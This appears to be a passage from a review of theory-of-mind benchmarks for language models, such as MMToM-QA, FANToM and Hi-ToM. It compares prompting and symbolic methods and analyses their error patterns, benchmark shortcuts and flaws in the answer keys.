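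## A direct comparison on 600 questions about a person searching a home

SimToM and SymbolicToM did well on stories like the Sally-Anne test, where an accurate record of who saw what is enough. Jin and colleagues compared both with BIP-ALM on MMToM-QA, where most questions require reasoning backwards from a person's actions. The comparison was published in August 2024 and used models from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but some of the errors behind them persist in much newer models.

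### The videos and the questions

MMToM-QA contains 134 videos of a simulated person looking for everyday objects in an apartment. Each question comes with a clip that stops partway through the search, an inventory of the apartment, and a written account of what the person has done so far. The text averages about 1,600 tokens, and most of it is irrelevant to the question.

Half of the 600 questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. Each has two options, one clearly more likely than the other. Jin and colleagues divide the questions into three belief types with 100 questions each and four goal types with 75 each. The table gives one example of each type, with the paper's label in brackets.

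| Type | What happens | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (1.1) | Elizabeth is about to open a fridge that contains wine | If she wants wine, does she think there is some in the fridge? | Yes |
| False belief (1.2) | Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains no cupcake | If she wants a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? | Yes |
| Passed container (1.3) | Charles passes the fridge, searches two cabinets and heads for the dishwasher | If he wants a salmon, does he think there is one in the fridge? | No |
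| Goal with true belief (2.1) | James opens and closes a fridge with apples in it, then walks to a cabinet that contains wine | Does he want wine or an apple? | Wine |
| Goal with false belief (2.2) | Mark walks towards a cabinet that contains a water glass | If he thinks there is no water glass in it, does he want a water glass or a cupcake? | Cupcake |
| Goal after looking (2.3) | Mary opens a cabinet that contains chips and closes it again | Does she want chips or a condiment bottle? | Condiment bottle |
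| Goal from path (2.4) | William opens and closes one cabinet, then walks towards another in the direction of the dishwasher | Does he want a wine glass or a dish bowl? | Dish bowl |

The full inventory lists a wine glass in the first cabinet, which William has just opened and closed. Anyone who notices this can rule out the wine glass without knowing where anything is in the room, although the question is supposed to require spatial reasoning because there is a dish bowl in the dishwasher further along his path. James's question is similar because he left the apples in the fridge. In these examples, three of the four goal types therefore rely on the same inference, that someone who sees an object and leaves it there probably wants something else.

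### Where the right answers come from

The answer key comes from the ideal observer, the program that knows what the simulated person has seen and can run the planner that controls her. At each step, it discards any belief that conflicts with what she has seen. It then simulates what she would do under each remaining pair of goal and belief, and discards the pair if the simulated actions differ from her actual ones. (In the published description, the program discards pairs whose simulated actions *match*, which must be a slip.) Each question compares one surviving pair with one discarded pair.

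The answer marked correct therefore may not be the person's actual goal. Mary might have been looking for a salmon. The key only implies that the planner could have acted as she did if given the goal of finding a condiment bottle, and would have acted differently if given the goal of finding chips. This standard is sensible because no observer could learn more from her actions, but the key is only as good as the planner's imitation of people.

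Jin and colleagues recruited 180 people online to answer 120 randomly chosen questions. Five people answered each question in each condition. With both video and text, participants gave the same answer as the answer key 93.0% of the time, and a majority agreed with the key on every question. Accuracy was 82.5% with text alone and 68.9% with video alone.

Some of the drop without video occurs because the text leaves out evidence. The written account of Charles's search never mentions that he passes the fridge, which is the whole basis for the right answer. People's accuracy on passed-container questions fell from 100% to 81.3% when they had only the text. On questions like Mary's, people did better with only the video (76.7%) than with only the text (65.0%), probably because it is easier to see someone shut a door on a bag of chips than to find the chips in a long inventory.

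### Scores from the text alone

SimToM and SymbolicToM work only on text, so the text-only version is the fairest basis for comparing the three methods. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%:

| Method | Beliefs | Goals | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.0 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| SimToM with GPT-4 | 64.3 | 40.7 | 52.5 |
| SymbolicToM with GPT-4 | 78.3 | 47.7 | 63.0 |
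| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 82.3 | 58.7 | 70.5 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 81.7 | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| People (sample of 120) | 91.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 |

GPT-J and LLaMA 2 scored 50.7% and 50.3% when asked the questions directly, and each scored about 20 points higher inside BIP-ALM. GPT-4 also does the parsing for BIP-ALM, so the small models did not beat GPT-4 by themselves. The comparison is between two ways of using GPT-4, one of which has a second model to score the actions.

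The overall scores hide very large differences between types:

| Type | GPT-4 | SimToM | SymbolicToM | BIP-ALM, GPT-J | BIP-ALM, LLaMA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 97.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| False belief | 12.0 | 15.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 95.8 |
| Passed container | 77.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 81.3 |
| Goal with true belief | 48.0 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 54.7 | 85.8 |
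| Goal with false belief | 42.7 | 44.0 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| Goal after looking | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 50.7 | 65.0 |
| Goal from path | 42.7 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 70.7 | 62.7 | 68.3 |

### Reporting the contents of the cabinet

In both true-belief and false-belief questions, the person is about to open a container, and the right answer is that she thinks the object is inside. The two types differ only in whether she is correct. GPT-4 answered correctly 97% of the time when the object was there and 12% when it was not. One would expect this pattern from a model that looked up the container's contents in the inventory and reported them as the person's belief.

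GPT-4's higher score of 77% on passed-container questions could also come from just reporting what is in the container. The fridge that Charles passed has no salmon in it, so a model that did this would get his question right.

SimToM raised the score on false-belief questions only from 12% to 15%. Its first step prompts GPT-4 to identify the events the character knows about, but in these stories no event happens without the character's knowledge. The list of what is inside closed cabinets misleads GPT-4, and a prompt about events probably leaves most of that list in place. A filter that removed the contents of every container the person had not yet opened might have done much better.

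SymbolicToM's improvement to 61% is harder to credit to belief tracking. The version Jin and colleagues ran selects the sentences that mention the objects in the question. For Jennifer, it keeps the sentence about two cupcakes in the microwave but drops the one listing what is in the living-room cabinet, because that list contains no cupcake. This removes the sentence that most directly contradicts her belief. For Elizabeth, whose belief is true, it keeps the sentence about wine in the fridge. So selecting by object tends to keep the true contents when they support the right answer and remove them when they don't.

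### Opening a cabinet and closing it again

The most striking failure was on questions like Mary's. GPT-4 and SimToM each got 2 of the 75 right, and SymbolicToM got none. Random guessing would have got about 37, and always choosing the opposite of GPT-4's answer would have scored 97%. A model that scores this far below chance is making a consistent mistake.

Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 assumes the goal must be one of the objects in the container the person has just opened. The inventory places the chips in the first kitchen cabinet, and Mary's last walk takes her to that cabinet, so GPT-4 answers that she wants chips. But opening the cabinet only shows that she thought it might contain what she wanted. Closing it without taking anything is strong evidence that she wants nothing she saw inside. SymbolicToM probably makes the mistake more likely, because it keeps the sentence about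 chips in the first cabinet while removing much of the rest.

Scoring actions one at a time should avoid this error. If Mary wanted the chips in front of her, a good policy would make closing the door very unlikely, as in the example where Emily closed the fridge on an apple. That low probability would outweigh any evidence from her opening it.

With text alone, BIP-ALM got 50.7% of these questions right with LLaMA 2 and 30.7% with GPT-J, which is well below chance. Adding the video raised the scores to 72.0% and 56.0%. The formula makes the right comparison, but its accuracy depends on the language model's probabilities. To get those right, the model has to have learned that people rarely close a door and leave the thing they want behind it.

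Larger models don't seem to learn this without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of scoring with video and text, tested untuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on these questions. The models scored 22.7%, 16.0% and 21.3%, respectively. Fine-tuning the smallest one raised its score to 62.7%. The untuned models may score poorly because "close" so often follows "open" in ordinary text that they assign it a high probability whatever the person wants. The answer would then depend on the earlier step, opening the cabinet, which favours the object inside because the prompt includes the hidden contents.

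These scores also depend on implementation details. Zhang and colleagues got 62.7% on the same questions with an untuned LLaMA 2 7B, whereas Jin and colleagues got 29.3% with what should be the same model and method. The two overall scores were almost identical, at 60.1% and 59.7%, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed the difference.

Models released since 2023 still make this error. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o concluded that a woman was looking for chips, even though it had a correct record of every state, including the moment when she found chips in a microwave and left them there. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 by itself gets 98.0% of the belief questions right but only 49.7% of the goal questions.

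### How fair the comparison is

The 63.0% for SymbolicToM in these tables measures how GPT-4 performs on a shortened text. It does not test the belief graphs that Sclar and colleagues designed, so it is weak evidence about belief graphs in general. Every scene has only one person and no question is second-order, so Jin and colleagues reduced the method to selecting sentences about the relevant objects, with no graphs to update or witnesses to identify. The complete method would probably not have done much better, since its rule for entering a room adds the contents of closed containers to what a character knows.

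BIP-ALM had an advantage that its rivals lacked, because Jin and colleagues had fine-tuned its language models on searches from the same simulator. Without this training, its text-only scores were 61.0% with GPT-J and 60.5% with LLaMA 2, slightly below SymbolicToM's 63.0%. The breakdown is more informative:

| Text only | Beliefs | Goals | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, untuned | 75.7 | 46.3 | 61.0 |
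| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, untuned | 72.3 | 48.7 | 60.5 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, fine-tuned | 82.3 | 58.7 | 70.5 |
| SymbolicToM with GPT-4 | 78.3 | 47.7 | 63.0 |

Untuned BIP-ALM did no better than guessing on questions about goals, where scoring actions ought to matter most. It scored about the same as SymbolicToM on these questions, so BIP-ALM's entire advantage over SymbolicToM there came from fine-tuning. As Jin and colleagues say, untuned BIP-ALM beats GPT-4 alone, but it leads on goals only because GPT-4 scored far below chance on those questions.

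They did fine-tune one rival, Video-LLaMA 2, on 7,088 examples from the same training videos. Its score with video and text rose from 40.2% to 47.5%, still no better than chance. However, those examples trained it to describe scenes and actions. None of the rivals received the more useful training given to BIP-ALM's models, which learned to predict the next action from a goal and a belief.

A few worked examples also change the ranking. GPT-4 scored 48.0% with no examples in the prompt, 58.5% with one, and 66.2% with two. The two-example score is higher than those of SymbolicToM and both untuned versions of BIP-ALM, and only 26 and 33 questions out of 600 behind the fine-tuned versions. Jin and colleagues play this down because no prompting method helped any rival on every question type. That is true, but a gain of 18 points from two examples is large, and the main table doesn't show it.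 Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its score to 44.7%.

With the two examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 100% on questions about the goals of a person with a false belief. It rose only to 39% on questions about false beliefs themselves, and fell to zero on questions like Mary's. If GPT-4 had learned from the examples to reason better about people in general, the gains would probably have been more even.

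The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of BIP-ALM's symbolic records from the benefit of scoring actions, since the methods it was compared with had neither. Yi and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached 88.3% when a program gave it a checked record of every state and it answered the question directly, without action likelihoods. GPT-4o is a newer model, so this doesn't prove that action scoring added little in 2024. Testing that would require giving GPT-4 the parsed states and belief lists from BIP-ALM and asking it the questions directly.

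### What a fixed answer would score

On true-belief and false-belief questions, the right answer is always that the person thinks the object is there, and on passed-container questions it is always that she thinks it isn't. A program that always answered "she thinks it is there" would therefore get 200 of the 300 belief questions right, or 66.7%, which is better than GPT-4 (62.0%) and SimToM (64.3%). If it guessed at random on the goal questions, it would score about 58% overall, again better than both.

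This program would also get every false-belief question right without representing anyone's beliefs, compared with 69% for BIP-ALM and 95.8% for people. A high score on false-belief questions alone is therefore weak evidence of understanding false beliefs. GPT-4's 12% on these questions is informative because it scored 97% on true-belief questions, and no fixed answer would produce such a gap.

A slightly better program could check whether the person is about to open the container named in the question, and answer "she thinks it is there" if so and "she thinks it is not" otherwise. By the definitions of the three types, it would get all 300 belief questions right. The rule has some justification, because opening a container is evidence that someone expects to find something inside, but it uses no probabilities and no record of what the person has seen.

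Questions about goals with a false belief also follow a pattern, in which the object named in the supposition is always the wrong answer. For example, Mark's question supposes that he thinks there is no water glass in the cabinet he is walking towards, then asks whether he wants a water glass or a cupcake. GPT-4 may have used this pattern to get its perfect score on this type after two examples. A program that used this rule and the one about opening containers, and guessed on the other 225 questions, would score about 81%. This is close to what people scored from the text, and higher than any version of BIP-ALM in the paper, with or without video.

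BIP-ALM can't have learned these patterns in training, because its training data included no questions. But the patterns still make its scores weaker evidence that hard inference was necessary. It would be easy to improve the test by adding people who open a cabinet for some other reason, or who pass a container while still thinking it might hold what they want.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) judged the benchmark more favourably in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They audited eight benchmarks for shortcuts and classed MMToM-QA as one of four without any. As part of the audit, they had a language model propose simple rules, and they flagged a benchmark if a rule beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. The fixed answer beats guessing by about 17 points on the belief questions and 8 points overall, so it would not be flagged. The rule about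 opening containers would be flagged, so the language model may never have proposed it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could miss some shortcuts.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80% of the questions, giving it the right answers without explanations. On the remaining questions, its text-only accuracy rose from 39.4% to 73.0%, about the same as BIP-ALM's. Some of this gain may come from learning how people search. But a few hundred labelled answers are also enough for a model to learn which kinds of question have which answers, and we can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

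### Real people in new apartments

A planner generated all the searches in the main test, so Jin and colleagues made a smaller test from human behaviour, with 40 videos and 120 questions. Three people who had never used the system controlled the simulated person and tried to reach assigned goals in two apartments that appear in neither the training data nor the main test.

| Method | Main test | Human behaviour |
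|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text only | 48.0 | 50.9 |
| SimToM with GPT-4, text only | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| SymbolicToM with GPT-4, text only | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, text only | 71.7 | 62.6 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, text only | 70.5 | 67.9 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, video and text | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, video and text | 76.7 | 77.0 |

Each score in the right-hand column is the plain average of the scores for each question type, though some types have more questions than others. Weighting every question equally instead would change each score by at most about 1.5 points.

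With video and text, BIP-ALM did as well on human behaviour as on the planner's. This is the paper's best evidence that fine-tuning taught the models something more general than how one planner behaves. The evidence is weaker with text alone, where the GPT-J version scored 9 points lower on human behaviour than on the planner's.

The test is small, though, with 15 questions per goal type, so one answer changes the score for that type by nearly 7 points. The three people also had simple assigned goals and acted through an avatar in the same simulator, which allows only a limited set of actions. Someone at home might open the fridge out of boredom or forget what they came for, but these three had little reason to do either. Jin and colleagues also generated the questions by the same method as before, so the right answers follow the same patterns.

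The prompted methods made the same mistakes as before. GPT-4 got all 16 true-belief questions right but only 6 of the 19 false-belief ones. On questions like Mary's, GPT-4 got 2 out of 15 right and SymbolicToM again got none.

### Where BIP-ALM goes wrong

Jin and colleagues attribute BIP-ALM's failures partly to information missing from the videos and partly to its symbolic descriptions, which leave out the direction the person is heading. They add that the language models sometimes plan badly and so give inaccurate action likelihoods.

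The scores suggest that the likelihoods are the most serious problem. With video and text, BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 got 80.0% of the goal-from-path questions right, its best result on any goal type and 9 points below people's. It fell furthest behind people on false beliefs, where it scored 68% and people scored 96.7%. Those questions don't require a sense of direction, and the inventory supplies whatever the video leaves out. The GPT-J version also fell furthest behind on false beliefs.

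Both fine-tuned versions of BIP-ALM scored about 20 points lower on false-belief questions than on true-belief questions, with or without the video. People scored almost the same on both types. In each type, someone who has never seen the object in question is about to open a container, and the object is absent only in the false-belief questions. BIP-ALM should do equally well on both, because what is actually inside shouldn't affect the probability of the person's action.

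One would expect this if the hidden contents in the scoring prompt were influencing the likelihoods, as they seemed to when Karen opened the oven. That would be a milder form of GPT-4's error, caused by the state field. The gap shrank to 6 points when the fine-tuned models had only the video, which doesn't show what is inside closed containers. But the untuned models still had a gap of about 20 points with video alone, so hidden contents can't be the whole explanation. Retraining the models without hidden contents in the scoring prompt and rerunning the false-belief questions would show how much of the gap those contents cause.

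## Where prompted models still lose track of beliefs

The models in the household comparison date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes about beliefs. Many of the remaining mistakes are easiest to see in conversations where people come and go while the others keep talking.

### Conversations that people join and leave

FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, consists of small talk among several people. Typically, someone leaves partway through, the others discuss something new, and the person comes back. The questions ask what a participant believes about the new topic, which participants could answer a question about it, and which have access to a given piece of information. Some questions offer a choice between two answers, while others require a complete list of names.

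On FANToM's strictest score, a model gets credit only if it answers every question about the same piece of information correctly. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3%, while graduate students scored 87.5%. In a 2026 re-run on 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The re-run used a language model to grade the answers, whereas the original used string matching and text similarity, so some of the improvement could come from the change in grading.

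The strict score matters because every question in a set depends on the same fact, namely who was present when somebody said something. Anyone who knows that fact should be able to answer all of them, and people do about equally well on every question type. The models did much better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something, which suggests they don't always work from one consistent record.

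But the strict score also magnifies small error rates. Suppose a set has six questions and a model gets each one right 94% of the time, with independent errors. It will get all six right only 69% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's score. A person who also gets 94% right, but whose errors all fall in the same few conversations, will score 94%. So GPT-5.5 may be making occasional slips in many conversations rather than misunderstanding a third of them. Those slips would still be a serious problem for an assistant that has to remember who knows what over hundreds of messages.

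In one conversation, Nathaniel joins after Josue has described how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake. When listing who knew something, it sometimes left out people who had been there to hear it because the conversation didn't explicitly confirm that they knew.

Models lose some points because of flaws in the benchmark. In one scenario, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he explained it. A model answered that he believes she does know, because he has mistaken her for Elena, and this answer is at least as good as the key's.

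### What SimToM adds to newer models

Jeon and Lee tested SimToM again on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These are the percentages of false-belief questions it answered correctly:

| Prompt | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.6 | 80.2 | 52.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 90.2 | 83.3 | 76.8 |
| SimToM | 91.5 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| PICTURE | 96.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 |

SimToM beat the plain prompt on all three benchmarks, including by 27 points on FANToM, but it beat chain-of-thought by only 1 to 5 points. Most of its advantage on conversations therefore came from letting the model reason before it answered. Jung and colleagues had found that SimToM halved GPT-4o's score on ToMi, so results for the same model and method can depend heavily on the exact prompts and answer format.

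PICTURE, Jeon and Lee's own method, gives the model the full story. The first prompt instructs the model to write down both what the character knows and what the character does not know, then think step by step. A second prompt extracts the answer. The idea came from an experiment in which Jeon and Lee inserted a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event Liam had missed. This substantially raised scores on false beliefs without lowering those on true beliefs.

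That is a little surprising, since Jung and colleagues found that a correct list of who perceived each event was not enough to make a model ignore what the character had missed. Perhaps the wording matters, because "Liam does not know that" states the conclusion next to the event, while with a list of witnesses the model must infer it from the absence of Liam's name.

PICTURE also made fewer mistakes than SimToM about what the character knew. In the sample of 50 questions where GPT-3.5 with SimToM had often kept or dropped the wrong events, PICTURE treated an unknown event as known in 2% of cases and a known event as unknown in 6%. On BigToM's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 86.0% with PICTURE, compared with 74.2% when step-by-step reasoning was added to SimToM's second prompt.

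### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Hi-ToM, a benchmark from 2023, tests longer chains of belief. Its stories describe several people moving objects between containers, leaving rooms and sometimes lying to each other. The questions range from where an object really is to where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks it is, which is a fourth-order question. Each question has 15 options, so guessing would score about 7%.

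Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, tested four newer models on 80 questions of each order. The table shows percentages of correct answers for three of them:

| Model and prompt | Real location | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, chain-of-thought | 100 | 88.8 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.4, SimToM | 100 | 92.5 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 80.0 |
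| Gemini 3 Flash, chain-of-thought | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimToM | 100 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B, chain-of-thought | 100 | 93.8 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, SimToM | 98.8 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The models nearly always answer correctly when asked where the object is, so they can follow the basic events. Their accuracy falls when the questions involve nested beliefs. SimToM, which filters the story, greatly improves GPT-5.4's and Gemma's accuracy on those questions. But on first-order questions, which ask what one person believes, it lowers accuracy for every model except GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, falls from 95% to 87.5%.

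Lei and colleagues' own method, RecToM, builds one perspective inside another:

1. The language model turns each event into facts to add or remove, and a program uses them to write out the full state after every event.
2. For the first person named in the question, the method keeps the states and events that the person could observe. Where the person could not observe the state, it carries forward what they last believed, changed only by anything they learned in the meantime.
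3. It treats this perspective as if it were the real world and repeats step 2 for the next person named.
4. The model answers a plain question about where the object is, using the final state of the last perspective.

RecToM finds where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is by constructing Anne's version of events and then constructing Sally's version from Anne's. In principle, this can handle the case where Sally watches through the window without Anne knowing, which SymbolicToM can't handle because it keeps a single list of witnesses. But RecToM's rules would have to let Anne overlook Sally, and the rules used for Hi-ToM assume that someone in a room knows the whole recorded state.

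RecToM scored 100% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, 99.5% with Gemma and 98.5% with Gemini. When Lei and colleagues had the language model, rather than the program, update the states, GPT-5.4 still scored 100%. When they removed the written states and kept only nested lists of events, its score fell to 93%. So GPT-5.4 can update a belief correctly if it writes the state down each time. Its errors with ordinary prompting probably come from losing track of the intermediate states, though the prompts differ in other ways too.

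The perfect scores also depend on Hi-ToM's rules about who observes what. Everyone notices people entering and leaving rooms, but only the two people involved know about a private remark. FANToM has no such rules for deciding how much of a conversation a latecomer heard. On 324 of its belief questions, GPT-5.4 scored 88.0% with chain-of-thought, 93.2% with SimToM and 97.5% with RecToM, while Gemini scored 83.0%, 85.5% and 91.4% with the same methods. In some of the remaining errors, a model assumed that someone who heard only the end of a discussion knew all of it. Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake about Nathaniel, and nesting beliefs more carefully will not correct it. RecToM also uses more tokens, about 6,600 per Hi-ToM question with GPT-5.4, compared with 2,300 for SimToM and 600 for chain-of-thought.

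Much smaller models gain little from prompts of this kind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports scores on Hi-ToM and on OpenToM, whose stories also involve characters' preferences. The paper's versions of both methods keep the full story in the prompt, and its version of SymbolicToM imitates the original with two prompts, having the model write its own belief tracker.

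| Model | Hi-ToM: plain | Hi-ToM: SimToM-style | Hi-ToM: SymbolicToM-style | OpenToM: plain | OpenToM: SimToM-style | OpenToM: SymbolicToM-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4 | 41.8 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 48.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 32.6 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 35.6 | 34.4 | 28.9 |

The effects range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 6. GPT-oss-20B did worse with its own belief tracker than without one, perhaps because it relied on a tracker that contained mistakes. These results are a reason to be cautious about having a weak model keep its own records.

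### Recognising a belief without using it

To predict or explain an agent's behaviour, a model has to use the beliefs it recognises. SimpleToM, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must judge whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, predict whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and judge whether, if she paid, that was reasonable.

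*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* gives separate scores for the three questions. Guessing would score 50% on each.

| Model and prompt | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answered example | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |
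| Qwen2.5 7B, reminder | 83.6 | 62.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, answered example | 81.2 | 60.5 | 45.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B, plain | 100 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-oss-20B, reminder | 100 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B, answered example | 100 | 73.4 | 26.8 |

With the plain prompt, Llama nearly always recognises that the character is unaware, but usually predicts that the character will act on the information anyway. Its average of 51.5% therefore doesn't reflect guessing, even though it is close to chance. GPT-oss-20B predicts behaviour fairly well but almost always judges that behaviour unreasonable, as if Mary should have known about the mould.

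The reminder puts the model's own earlier answer about awareness into the prompt before the question about behaviour or reasonableness. This adds no information that the model had not produced itself, yet it raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Llama must often have been able to work out the belief but failed to use it. Even with the reminder, it got more than a third of the behaviour predictions wrong.

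Larger models also show the gap between recognising a belief and using it. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly 49.5% of the time, and 82.8% with a reminder. Yi and colleagues found a related gap on the household questions, where GPT-4o with chain-of-thought got 85.3% of the belief questions right but only 43.5% of the goal questions.

However, the 99.4% for recognition is less impressive than it looks, because every SimpleToM story is about someone who lacks a key piece of information. A program that always answered "not aware" would score 100%. The answered example also shows a character acting in ignorance and marks that as correct, which may teach the model a pattern. This might explain some of the improvement in predicting behaviour, although the example didn't help Llama or Qwen judge whether the behaviour was reasonable.

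The scoring method also complicates the results. A program added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and chose the option with the higher total, so the models did not write out their answers. As in Tan and colleagues' cooking game, comparing two different actions this way favours the shorter one. The method also seems to prevent the models from reasoning before they answer, so the scores may understate what they can do when they write out their thoughts.

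Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, offer a possible clue to the mechanism. They gave models with about 7 billion parameters short texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is red. Copying small parts of a model's internal activity from one text to another could change which colour it named, and copying a different part could switch its answer between Anna's belief and reality. The models therefore seem to store the colour separately from the choice of whose view to report.

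When the text to complete mentioned neither Anna's thoughts nor reality, the models gave the real colour by default. The question of what Mary will do next doesn't mention her thoughts either, so a model might have her belief available and still answer from reality. This is a conjecture, because Steele and colleagues tested colour completions, not predictions of behaviour.

Prompted models also have difficulty when beliefs change over time. DynToM, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows two characters through five scenes. In one example, a hotel employee called Henry suspects some guests in the lobby, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later suspects a staff member of theft. Some questions ask what Henry believes in a particular scene, and others ask how his belief changes across the five scenes. The questions have seven or eight options, so guessing would score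 about 14%.

Llama scored 19.7% with a plain prompt, 24.5% with the best prompt that gave no answers, and 32.6% with up to four answered questions about the same characters. Qwen's corresponding scores were 35.7%, 38.4% and 39.9%. GPT-oss-20B scored at about the level of guessing throughout.

One control added a correct table of each belief, emotion, intention and action in every scene to the prompt for the harder questions. With this table, Qwen scored 42.2% overall, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%, so losing track of individual beliefs can't be the main reason for the low scores. These models also have trouble comparing the entries and describing what changed, or perhaps just choosing among long answer options.

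### What goes wrong when a program keeps the record

Yi and colleagues tried the same kind of control with stronger models and had more success. In their method, PDDL-MIND, a language model translates the opening scene and the events into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The translation uses seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. A program carries out each action that is possible in the current state, ignores the others, and records the new state, including who has seen each object and heard each remark. The language model then answers the question from this record.

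The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy on MMToM-QA and on MuMA-ToM, which has pairs of people:

| What GPT-4o works from | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, with chain-of-thought | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| Translated events, without computed states | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| Translated events and computed states | 88.3 | 88.8 |

The full method eliminated about 70% of the errors on MMToM-QA and 80% of those on MuMA-ToM. Translating the story alone helped a lot, and computing the states added another 9 to 11 points. GPT-4o did worse when it had to invent the rules for how actions change the world, scoring 74.9% and 78.9%.

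Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining failures, 20 from each benchmark. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. For example, the language model once classified a kitchen cabinet as a location instead of an object, so the program didn't let David open it. The record then showed that he hadn't seen inside any cabinet, which left GPT-4o little evidence for inferring his goal. In the other 27, the record was correct but GPT-4o reasoned badly from it, as in the earlier example of the woman who left the chips in the microwave.

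Reasoning errors make up two-thirds of the failures that remained after the program had prevented most of the others, not two-thirds of all errors. The full method gets about 12% of questions wrong, so reasoning errors affect roughly 8% of questions. GPT-4o alone got 39% of the MMToM-QA questions wrong. With only 40 cases, the true share of reasoning errors among the remaining failures could easily be anywhere from a half to four-fifths.

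The division between tracking and reasoning is also debatable. PDDL-MIND's record shows who has seen and heard what, and establishing that is a large part of working out what they believe. Yi and colleagues count this as tracking, but if it counts as reasoning about beliefs, the program has done much of that reasoning for the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that the record helps newer models in a different way. On MMToM-QA's belief questions, the model scored 93.3% with chain-of-thought alone and 92.7% with the record added. But the record raised its score on goal questions from 51.5% to 89.0%. The record shows which objects a person saw and left where they were, which is the most useful evidence for many of these questions, even though it doesn't state anyone's goals.

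On FANToM's questions about who knows or has access to something, PDDL-MIND with GPT-4o averaged 80.0%. Yi and colleagues compare this with 87.5% for people, which they describe as an average over questions. The 2026 re-run treats 87.5% as the strict score instead. If that is right, people's average must be at least that high, and the gap is probably larger than 7.5 points.

A model can also answer questions correctly despite keeping a faulty record of what characters know. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write out the relevant facts and beliefs in 895 short stories, and to label beliefs from a reference list. The models were 56% to 75% accurate at labelling whether information was private, shared or public, one of their weakest results. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but recorded that a character knew about an event that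 happened while the character was away. Gemma 3 27B came second at writing out beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions.

The exact scores for writing out beliefs are only rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference list, and GPT-5 judged whether a model's beliefs matched it. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking hardly changed.

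### Acting on what a partner knows

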